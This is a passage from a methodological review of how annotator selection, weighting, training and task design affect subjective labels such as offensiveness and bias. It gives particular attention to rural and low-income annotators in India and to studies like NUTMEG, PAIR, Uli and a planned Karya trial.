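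Low agreement can come from carelessness or misunderstanding as well as from a different outlook. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore compared social groups in the sentiment data:

| Group | Average kappa with the majority label |
|---|---|
| White | 0.42 |
| Black | 0.37 |
| Moderate | 0.42 |
| Conservative | 0.40 |
| Liberal | 0.38 |

The gap between white and Black annotators was statistically significant (p = 0.03), while the differences by politics and gender were not. The racial gap was small, about a fifth of the standard deviation within each group. Each item had only about four labels, and each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority label, which raised everyone's score.

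The statistical significance of the racial difference is doubtful. The degrees of freedom reported for the overall test of race imply about 2,390 observations, but the dataset has only 1,481 annotators, so the analysis may have counted some people more than once. If the same averages had come from 1,481 people, the test's p-value would be about 0.10 instead of the reported 0.02.

The stronger result is that the vote poorly represents many individual annotators. We do not know whether rural or low-income people were over-represented among them, because Prabhakaran and colleagues did not analyse residence or income.

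### Publishing individual labels

Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that dataset builders release each annotator's labels. They distinguish four levels of detail in released datasets. Most datasets contain only the final label. Some give the proportion of annotators who chose each label, which shows that annotators disagreed about an item but not whether the same people are repeatedly in the minority. Others publish individual labels under anonymous identifiers, and a few add information about the annotators' backgrounds.

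The proportions would show that about a third of annotators objected to the joke, which is much more informative than the label "not offensive". The identifiers would show whether certain annotators objected to many jokes of the same kind. Only the background information would show that rural annotators objected twice as often as the others.

Releasing each annotator's labels also lets later users decide how to use them. A website with a fixed rule about slurs might take the majority label, while researchers studying rural opinion could use only the rural annotators' labels. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite a model that learns to predict each annotator's labels separately and estimates its own uncertainty, without a significant loss of accuracy.

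Releasing more detail does not restore opinions lost at an earlier stage, and it also passes on every careless answer. Users of a dataset like the one from Kannauj would need to know that the annotators had trouble with the task, or they might mistake random answers for a wide range of rural opinion.

### A separate label for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model designed to remove careless answers without removing minority views. Older models, such as MACE, assume that each item has one correct label. They estimate each annotator's reliability and give less weight to people who often disagree with the rest. NUTMEG instead assumes that each item has one correct label for each group of annotators.

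In the model, an annotator answers conscientiously with probability θ and then gives the group's label. Otherwise the annotator answers from habit, choosing "offensive" with probability ξ whatever the item. The chance that a rural annotator answers "offensive" is therefore

θ + (1 − θ)ξ if "offensive" is the rural label, and (1 − θ)ξ if it is not.

With θ at 0.9 and ξ at 0.5, these are 0.95 and 0.05. The model uses the answers to estimate the most likely group labels and reliabilities. If several rural annotators object to the same jokes, it infers that objecting is the rural view. If only one does, it lowers its estimate of that annotator's reliability.

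Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew everyone's true opinion. They created 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and gave each of 500 items five labels. As the groups disagreed about more items, MACE, majority voting and three other established methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's opinions. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's opinions, and it recovered the majority's nearly as well as the other methods did.

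It was also better at identifying careful annotators. Its reliability estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A client using an older model could therefore mistake careful annotators who disagree with each other for unreliable ones.

Small groups still need many more labels. In another simulation, the two groups disagreed on a fifth of the items. When the minority made up 30 per cent of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its opinions with 92 per cent accuracy. When it made up 10 per cent, even 15 labels were not enough. Both five labels at 30 per cent and 15 at 10 per cent provide an average of 1.5 minority labels per item, so the number of minority opinions matters, not the total. The 92 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because always copying the majority's opinion would be right on the 80 per cent of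 items where the groups agreed.

If 15 per cent of annotators were rural and each item got five labels, 44 per cent of items would have no rural label. NUTMEG can estimate the missing labels from how rural annotators labelled other items to which the remaining groups gave the same labels. This assumes that rural people will react to a new joke as they did to other jokes that urban people had judged alike. Ivey and colleagues did not use these estimates when they trained models on real data, because the estimates might add noise.

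Those real data were the POPQUORN ratings of politeness and offensiveness, which the researchers divided by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted new annotators' responses better than models trained on majority votes, MACE labels or individual labels. For offensiveness, NUTMEG made no significant difference. This fits the reanalysis by Maurer and colleagues, in which no group difference in offensiveness ratings remained significant once the model included annotator baselines. The researchers left out any group that supplied 5 per cent or less of the labels, so the experiment does not show how well NUTMEG works for the smallest minorities.

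Assuming one correct label per group is a serious limitation for subjective labels. If 60 per cent of rural people object to a joke, the model will tend to treat the other 40 per cent's labels on that item as careless mistakes. This replaces the national majority vote with something like a rural one. The opinions of poor villagers who disagree with better-off ones could then be lost a second time.

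NUTMEG also cannot distinguish a shared opinion from a shared misunderstanding. If a poor translation misleads every rural annotator in the same way, NUTMEG will output their answers as the rural view.

### Weighting annotators to match the population

Survey researchers often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. The weight is

w = group's share of the population / group's share of the annotators

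In the example, each rural annotator gets a weight of 0.35/0.15 = 2.333, and each of the others gets 0.65/0.85 = 0.765. With 100 annotators, weighting raises the share who object to the joke from 34.5 per cent to 40.5 per cent, the true figure for the country.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it depends more heavily on 15 people. A standard formula for the effective number of annotators is

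(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 100² / (15 × 2.333² + 85 × 0.765²) ≈ 76

The weighted estimate is therefore about as precise as one from 76 annotators who matched the population. If quality checks had reduced the rural annotators to three in 100, each would have a weight of 11.7 and the effective number of annotators would be only 22.

Weighting does not improve the estimate for rural people themselves. If nine of the 15 rural annotators object, the true share of rural people who would object could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 80 per cent.

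Eckman and colleagues adapted this idea to training data, using the simulated strict and lenient annotators described earlier. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), copies labels from under-represented groups. When six lenient and three strict annotators had labelled each tweet but the population was evenly split, PAIR added one copy of every strict label. In the jokes example, each rural label would appear three times and every other label once, so 45 of the 130 labels, or 34.6 per cent, would be rural.

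For offensive language, models trained on the copied labels estimated probabilities about as well as models trained on a balanced pool. Copying hardly changed the yes-or-no predictions, which the skewed pool had not harmed much. For hate speech, copying did not help overall, though it seemed to help with tweets that divided the annotators. The researchers simulated each set of labels only once, so some of these results may be due to chance.

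Weights suit proportions better than votes. On a panel with one rural and two other annotators, the rural vote counts for 2.333 and the other two total 1.53, so the rural annotator always outvotes them. Across the whole dataset, weighted votes would call the joke offensive 36 per cent of the time, the same as votes in a representative pool. But on almost a third of items one rural annotator would decide the label, and on most of the rest the panel would include no rural annotator.

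The traits used for weighting also have to be related to the labels. If rural and urban people agree about an item, weighting by residence does not change the average but still reduces the effective sample size from 100 annotators to 76. The evidence that residence affects labels is weak, so a project should check for a difference in its own data before weighting by it. Eckman and colleagues add that annotators sometimes misreport their traits, and that the method needs reliable population figures for comparison.

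Weighting cannot correct for a complete absence of rural annotators, because the formula would divide by zero. It can also fall short when the rural annotators who take part differ from other rural people. Suppose half of rural people have good broadband and 45 per cent of them object to the joke, while 75 per cent of the other half object. The rural average is still 60 per cent, but all the rural annotators on the platform come from the half with good broadband. Without weights, the estimate for the country is 32.3 per cent. Weighting raises it to 35.3 per cent, a little over a third of the way to the true 40.5 per cent. The estimate is still too low because weighting treats these annotators as representative of all rural people, including those without good broadband, who object more often.

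Weighting by broadband access as well would not help, since the sample contains nobody without broadband. The project would have to reach them some other way, perhaps by lending them devices or collecting labels in person.

### What datasets report about annotators

Later users of a dataset can correct for a missing group only if they know it is missing. Of the 135 hate speech datasets that Wang, Caines and Hutchings reviewed, 78 gave no information about annotators' demographics. The table shows how many reported each trait.

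| Trait | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Age | 33 |
| Gender | 33 |
| Language | 32 |
| Education | 18 |
| Nationality or other location | 18 |
| Occupation, income or another proxy for socio-economic status | 10 |
| Political leaning | 3 |

Only about 7 per cent of the datasets report anything about annotators' socio-economic status beyond their education. The review does not count urban or rural residence separately. At most, some of the 18 datasets that report a location may include it.

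The review covers publicly available datasets, so it does not show what companies record privately. If a dataset has no description of its annotators, they may still have been representative, but nobody outside the project can check.

Quality checks are almost as poorly documented. For about half of the datasets (69), they are either unreported or unclearly described. The documentation for ten crowdsourced datasets lists criteria for choosing annotators, such as approval rate or location. When such rules are not reported, a user who sees high agreement cannot tell whether the annotators agreed from the start or the project removed those who disagreed.

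Díaz and colleagues propose that dataset builders answer questions about how they chose annotators, which perspectives they sought or excluded, and how the individual answers relate to the final labels. For a rural minority, it would help to add a count at each stage: how many rural people applied, how many passed the checks, how many labels they gave, and how often the final label matched theirs. A project could publish these totals without releasing anyone's personal details. If 15 per cent of applicants were rural but only 3 per cent of those who passed were, the project would need to examine the checks before spending money on further recruitment.

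## Pre-testing, intensive training and simpler tasks

Recruiting more rural or low-income annotators helps only if their labels reflect what they think. In Kannauj, most of the labels didn't reflect what the women thought, because they could not follow the training or much of the material. A team can find such problems by pre-testing the task before it collects any real labels. It tries the task on people like the intended annotators and checks how they understand it. Survey researchers do this with questionnaires, and their methods also suit labelling tasks.

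### Checking how people understand the question

In a think-aloud interview, an annotator works through a few items while saying what she reads, what she thinks the question means and how she arrives at an answer. The interviewer then asks follow-up questions, such as how she would explain "biased" in her own words. A few interviews can change a task a lot. For *PREVis* (2024), a questionnaire about how readable charts are, researchers interviewed 11 people and revised the questions between rounds. They dropped 11 questions and replaced the word "cluttered" with two clearer ones, "crowded" and "messy".

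These interviews reveal misreadings that the annotator doesn't know about. Bhowmick, a doctoral researcher at Harvard, describes testing a survey in January 2025 with workers in Ranchi, in eastern India. One question asked whether a man valued his wife's opinion on major purchases, but because of a translation problem, the men thought it asked whether they needed her permission. A man who always consults his wife might honestly answer "no", and would answer "no" again a month later, so someone would discover the mistake only by watching him answer or asking what he meant.

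Comprehension checks do a similar job for larger groups. They are short questions about the rules with clear-cut answers, such as whether an annotator may pick the same sentence as both the most and the least biased. One such question would probably have exposed the problem in Kannauj on the first day. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) lists other techniques, including asking people to paraphrase a question, rate their confidence or respond to short invented cases. Comprehension checks don't identify people who know the rules but misread a particular sentence.

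The next step is a pilot, which runs the real task on a small scale and repeats some items. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* cites 30 people as the minimum for a useful pilot. Repeating items helps the team detect guessing, rushing and tiredness. Suppose each annotator answers 20 yes-or-no items twice, a few days apart, and the team looks for at least 15 matching answers. An annotator with a 90 per cent chance of repeating each answer has a 99 per cent chance of reaching 15, compared with 2 per cent for someone who answers by tossing a coin.

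The choice of repeated items matters, though. A person who answers without reading, and picks "not offensive" four times out of five, will give the same answer as before 68 per cent of the time and has about a one-in-three chance of passing. If half of the repeated items are ones she first called offensive, her expected match rate falls to 50 per cent.

### Practice, local rewriting and simpler answers

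In-person practice lets a trainer see problems that a video call hides, such as an annotator who can't read the small print on her phone or who taps the wrong button. The first practice items need not involve the dataset's subject. For Best-Worst Scaling, a trainer could ask for the largest and smallest of a buffalo, a goat, a hen and an ant. Someone who picks the goat for both has not understood the format. Someone who gets the animals right but picks the same sentence as both the most and the least gender-biased probably has trouble with the sentences or with the word "bias". Local training can also reach people whom platforms do not. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech datasets in African languages, trained native speakers because the usual platforms had no suitable annotators.

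Local rewriting deals with unfamiliar words and references. Instead of translating "mowing the lawn", someone from the district writes a sentence about a chore that people there do. Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues (2023), in *The Uli Dataset*, did this with their instructions. They wrote guidelines in English, then Hindi and Tamil speakers on the team chose new examples that served the same purpose. If rural annotators' answers become more consistent after a rewrite, the old wording was part of the problem. However, a rewritten sentence is a new item, so a team comparing rural and urban annotators must give both groups the new version.

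A simpler response format gives an annotator less to keep in mind. For example, she might see one sentence at a time and answer "yes", "no" or "I don't understand". A team can test whether the original format is causing problems by giving half of the pilot group the simple version and half the original, using the same sentences. However, yes-or-no answers bring back the differences between annotators' baselines that Best-Worst Scaling removes, and they don't record degrees of bias.

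### An urban-rural gap that came from the transcripts

Measurement error can produce a gap between urban and rural people where none exists. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, set out to test whether speech recognition systems from Amazon, Google and Microsoft worked equally well for different groups of Indians. They recorded 112 high school and college students from rural and urban areas, all of whom spoke English as a second language. They then hired freelance transcribers with an educational background like that of annotators at Indian labelling firms, and compared each system's output with the human transcripts. The standard measure is the word error rate:

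WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the system got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the human transcript. The formula treats the human transcript as correct.

Suppose a student says "he go to market yesterday" and the system writes exactly that. Measured against a faithful human transcript, the system's error rate is zero. But if the transcriber has written "he went to the market yesterday", the system appears to have got one word wrong and left one out, an error rate of 2/6, or 33 per cent.

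Similarly, in the audit, the rural students' English contained more grammatical slips, which the urban transcribers corrected despite instructions not to. With the raw transcripts, all three systems seemed to perform much worse for rural speakers. Mishra and Gorana's team undid the grammatical corrections and later restored filler words such as "umm" and half-finished words. The measured error rate fell only for rural speakers, which closed the gap. The three systems' average error rates ended close to 10 per cent.

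Without the cleaning, a company might have paid for more recordings of rural speech when the fault was in the transcripts. Even when every annotator has the same habit, their errors may not cancel out, because the habit may affect only one group's items. This is a good reason to check the measurement before attributing a gap to differences between people.

The audit has some weaknesses. Mishra and Gorana show the gap only in a chart, without a significance test, and their own team did the cleaning. They had also hoped to compare richer and poorer speakers, but report no such comparison.

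It is also only partial evidence about subjective labels. Once a team has decided that a transcript should keep every slip and "umm", anyone can check it against the recording, but there is no similar way to settle whether a joke is offensive. If a team "cleaned" rural annotators' labels until they matched urban ones, that gap would disappear too, and we would learn nothing from it. With subjective labels, the team has to correct the task and then ask the annotators again.

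### Activists who discussed their disagreements

The Uli dataset shows what a large investment in annotators can achieve. It contains 7,600 to 8,000 Twitter posts in each of Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. The annotators were activists and researchers who had experienced gendered abuse or worked with people who had. Sixteen of them stayed to the end. At least a third identified as coming from vulnerable religious or caste backgrounds, including Muslims and Dalits (people from the lowest castes in the traditional hierarchy), but most came from cities such as Delhi and Chennai. Uli therefore represents people affected by the abuse much better than it represents rural India.

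Four members of the research team first spent three months labelling small batches and discarding categories. They opened the task to the other annotators once their own agreement exceeded 0.3. Arora and colleagues then paired the annotators. Both members of a pair labelled the same 100 posts, discussed every disagreement, and repeated the exercise two or three times.

The discussions showed that some annotators had misunderstood the guidelines, while others had imagined different circumstances for the same post, such as who was writing to whom. To address these differing assumptions, the team changed the question to ask separately whether a post would be gendered abuse when directed at a person of marginalised gender and when not.

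Considerable disagreement remained after all this work, as Krippendorff's alpha shows:

| Question | English | Hindi | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse when not directed at a person of marginalised gender? | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Abuse when directed at such a person? | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Explicit or aggressive language? | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

These figures come from about a fifth of the posts, since only one person labelled each of the others. There is no figure from before the paired practice, so we can't tell how much it helped.

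Some of the remaining disagreement looks like measurement error. A post that is gendered abuse even when it isn't directed at a woman should also be abuse when it is directed at one. Yet annotators answered "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second 1,035 times, and two people accounted for 646 of those cases. The paper's explanations of the two questions appear to be swapped. If annotators saw the same explanations, some may have followed the explanation and others the question. Paired practice can miss this error if both people in a pair make it.

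This pattern is visible only because Arora and colleagues published the individual labels.

### Older and younger labellers in South Korea

*A Labeling Task Design for Supporting Algorithmic Needs* (You, Park and colleagues, 2022) is a study of 75 people who labelled objects and actions in television clips for a government project. Social enterprises hired the workers, who had an average age of 50 and included older people, women returning after a career break and defectors from North Korea. All of them received initial training. Managers checked their work and sent comments almost every day, and the workers could ask questions in group chats throughout the three months of work.

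The hardest part was the response format. Workers had to find at least six labels for each clip in a list of 1,763. Many older workers memorised common labels or wrote them in a notebook. One woman from North Korea searched for "basket", found nothing and assumed her South Korean vocabulary was at fault, but the list did not contain the word. Anyone looking only at her labels would have seen that she had not marked a basket, but not why. Managers simplified the task for people with developmental disabilities by asking them to mark just one thing, such as heads or cars.

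The groups chose noticeably different labels. Older workers used "plum blossom" 253 times, while younger workers never used it, although they produced twice as many labels. Younger workers used "cook", meaning the job, 979 times, and older workers used it 22 times. But the groups watched different clips, and a few cookery programmes could account for hundreds of the "cook" labels.

Raw counts can also mislead. You et al. report that women chose more kitchenware labels than men. Women labelled 612 skillets and men 393, but women also produced far more labels in total, and skillets made up about 13 in every 10,000 labels for both groups. The rates for dishes still differ, at 89 per 10,000 labels for women and 50 for men.

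The paper gives no agreement statistic, but the group chats probably raised agreement by settling doubtful cases. When one worker asked how to label a reporter in a firefighter's uniform, colleagues gave their opinions and a manager then ruled that, without a microphone, he counted as a firefighter. Such rulings are sensible when a client needs consistent names for objects, but if the workers had been rating offensive jokes, they would have replaced the workers' opinions with the manager's.

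The government restricted access to workers' education and socio-economic status, so the researchers could not compare richer and poorer labellers.

### Crowd workers with written instructions only

Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, gave annotators much less help, providing written instructions but no practice session or feedback. The 109 American workers on Mechanical Turk first decided whether each of 15 tweets was misogynistic hate speech, then labelled 15 other tweets as one of five kinds of hate speech or "not hate speech".

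Alpha was 0.15 for the yes-or-no question. In the second task, it was 0.09 for the exact kind of hate speech and 0.16 if we count only whether workers saw any.

The longer list of answers seems to have changed people's judgements. Three researchers, one of them an expert in discrimination law, had labelled the tweets beforehand. When workers judged tweets that the researchers considered harmless, they saw hate speech 28 per cent of the time with the yes-or-no question and 50 per cent of the time with the longer list. For tweets that the researchers considered hateful, the figure rose from 50 to 75 per cent.

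Hettiachchi and colleagues take the second increase as a sign that clear instructions and examples help. But both figures rose by similar amounts, so it seems more likely that workers just became readier to call a tweet hateful. Five of the six answers were now kinds of hate speech, which may have led workers to think that most tweets contained some.

The researchers also report that left-leaning workers were more "accurate", meaning they matched the researchers' labels more often. On the yes-or-no question, they matched 70 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for right-leaning workers and 58 per cent for centrists. But someone who answered "not hate speech" every time would have scored about 64 per cent, so the measure depends heavily on how readily people call something hate speech. The survey also asked about weekly income, but the paper reports no result for it.

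In interviews, nine other workers shared their screens and explained their decisions as they labelled. Several put what they thought the client wanted before their own views because they feared losing their pay. One called being subjective "a big no-no" on the platform, and another followed a client's rules about hate speech while disagreeing with them. No training session would fix this problem. A client who wants honest opinions has to convince workers that they will be paid whatever their opinions are.

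The three projects compare as follows:

| | Uli | South Korea | Misogyny study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 16 activists and researchers, mostly urban | 75 community workers | 109 American crowd workers |
| Training | Paired practice on 100 posts, two or three times | Initial training, then almost daily feedback | Written instructions with examples |
| Agreement (alpha) | 0.26 to 0.72 | Not reported | 0.15 and 0.16 for yes or no, 0.09 for kinds |
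| Remaining differences | Judgements of directed abuse, possible confusion of two questions | Labels differed by age and gender, but so did the clips | Related to politics and attitudes to women |

Agreement was higher in Uli than in the misogyny study, but the training may not be the reason. Uli's annotators cared about the subject and shared a background in activism, which would also raise agreement.

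### When training teaches an opinion

The main objection to intensive training is that it can raise agreement by changing what annotators think, or at least what they say. *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026), which presents a questionnaire about lucky discoveries online, describes two ways to use think-aloud interviews. A descriptive interview records how people interpret a question, while a reparative one also moves their interpretation towards the researcher's.

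Trainers can easily slip from correcting a misreading to correcting an opinion, and both raise annotators' agreement with the trainer. Suppose a woman says that a joke about a foolish wife is not biased. If she thought "biased" meant "rude", the trainer should explain the word. But if she understood the question and thinks the joke is harmless, a trainer who explains why it is harmful is teaching her an opinion.

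Annotators may not be in a position to resist the classifications they are given. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, spent several weeks observing work at two annotation companies. They found that people above the annotators imposed the classifications, and that this mostly seemed natural to those involved. The workers in the misogyny study were also ready to adopt a client's standard to be paid.

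Figures from *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) show how hard it is to tell the two effects apart afterwards. When two annotators scored 250 texts a second time, their new scores correlated more strongly with each other's (0.68) than with their own earlier scores (0.58 and 0.42). They may have come to understand the task better, or they may have adopted a shared opinion about what counts as subjective, and the correlations would look the same either way.

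The objection hardly applies to a dataset with prescriptive guidelines, but someone still has to choose the standard. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) recommends that annotators help write the guidelines. This would bring in more views, though the guidelines might still reflect whichever annotators spoke up most.

Training does not always produce uniform labels either. Chance and colleagues cite a study by Waseem in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even though both groups had received training.

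### Training on the mechanics and checking consistency

A team can reduce the risk by teaching only the mechanics of the task. The trainer explains the app, the answer options and the vocabulary. She gives feedback only on items that almost nobody disputes and doesn't discuss contested ones. Later the team repeats some contested items. If an annotator can explain the question correctly and gives the same answer both times, the team keeps her label, even if it is unusual.

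Some items are clear-cut enough to use for practice. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, pairs of annotators agreed 56 to 69 per cent of the time on contested topics and more than 90 per cent of the time on clear-cut ones. But the people who choose the clear-cut items must include some who are like the intended annotators, because an item that seems obvious to 20 graduates in an office may divide people in a village.

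The closest recent test of this approach is *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 25 annotators looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in invented conversations with teenagers. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were teachers, parents and adolescents. After training in the software and the definitions, each annotator labelled 30 conversations. The researchers then held a question-and-answer session, in which they used no conversation as an example to avoid influencing particular judgements. The annotators then labelled about 174 more conversations, and finally the original 30 again.

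| | Agreement between people, first round | Agreement between people, second round | Agreement with own earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.383 | 0.405 | 0.514 |
| Others | 0.290 | 0.286 | 0.394 |
| All | 0.319 | 0.327 | 0.442 |

Agreement between annotators did not change statistically significantly overall. This is encouraging, because it suggests that several weeks of work and a question session did not push them towards a common opinion. But everyone had studied the definitions before the first round, so any effect of that training had already occurred, and there was no untrained group for comparison.

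The alpha of 0.442 in the last column is less encouraging. It means that people disagreed with their own earlier labels 56 per cent as much as chance would produce, while different people disagreed with one another about 68 per cent as much as chance. By this rough comparison, individuals' inconsistency over a few weeks could account for more than four fifths of the disagreement between people, leaving less than a fifth for stable differences of viewpoint. Part of the change within each person may have been learning rather than carelessness. Annotators felt more competent and more certain by the end, and worked faster, but this does not show that their labels improved.

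Markiewicz and colleagues also cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that people's agreement with their own earlier labels declines over time. A team that repeats items after an hour will therefore measure higher self-agreement than one that waits a month.

Labels also stay more varied when annotators check their own work than when others check it. *VariErr NLI* (2024) compares the two approaches on the sentence pairs that Chew and colleagues later analysed. When the researchers kept the labels that annotators still accepted on reviewing their own work, an average of 1.50 different labels per item remained. When they relied on the other annotators' judgements, the average was 1.28. Some of the labels that only the peers rejected may have been real errors, but others may have been defensible minority readings.

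Consistency checks can't rule out that training has changed annotators' opinions, because an opinion learned from a trainer can be as stable as any other. A direct test would randomly assign annotators to practise on either clear-cut or contested items, then have everyone label the same new contested items. If the group that practised on contested items gave answers closer to the trainer's, the training had taught them an opinion or a standard. None of the studies described here ran such a test, but it need not be expensive. With 50 annotators in each group, 20 items each and a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same person, a team would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 11 percentage points between the groups.

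### A trial of whether labelling changes attitudes

The content of a labelling task might influence annotators even without a trainer. A planned trial on the Karya platform would test this directly. Karya began as a research project at Microsoft, according to Microsoft Research's *Digital Labor*, and later became a separate company. The poverty research network J-PAL lists the trial in its summary *Jobs of the Future and Gender Norms in India*, which reports that about 50,000 people work through Karya.

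The trial's registration, *Jobs of the Future and Gender Norms in India* (Bhowmick, 2025), describes a plan to randomly assign 630 men and 600 women to three groups of 410. Over about four weeks, each person would complete 100 tasks: reading passages aloud, transcribing recordings and labelling images. One group would receive material designed to challenge traditional gender roles, without being told its purpose. A second would be told that the tasks were meant to prompt reflection on gender inequality. The control group would receive neutral material.

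The researcher plans to measure stated attitudes, how couples divide housework and whether men would refer their wives for work with Karya. The researcher would also test whether participants judge women's work more harshly by having them check the work of a colleague whose gender is varied at random. With 410 people in each group, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups.

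If the disguised material changes attitudes, researchers who ask people to label hundreds of sentences about gender will have to consider whether the early sentences affect the later labels. They could check by randomizing the order for each annotator and repeating some of the first items at the end. If the trial finds no change, researchers could worry less about the content of tasks, but the result would be weak evidence about the effect of a trainer who gives feedback in person.

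The trial has no public results yet. The intervention was due to run from June to December 2025, but the registry entry, last updated on 31 July 2026, still lists the study as "in development" and the intervention as not completed.
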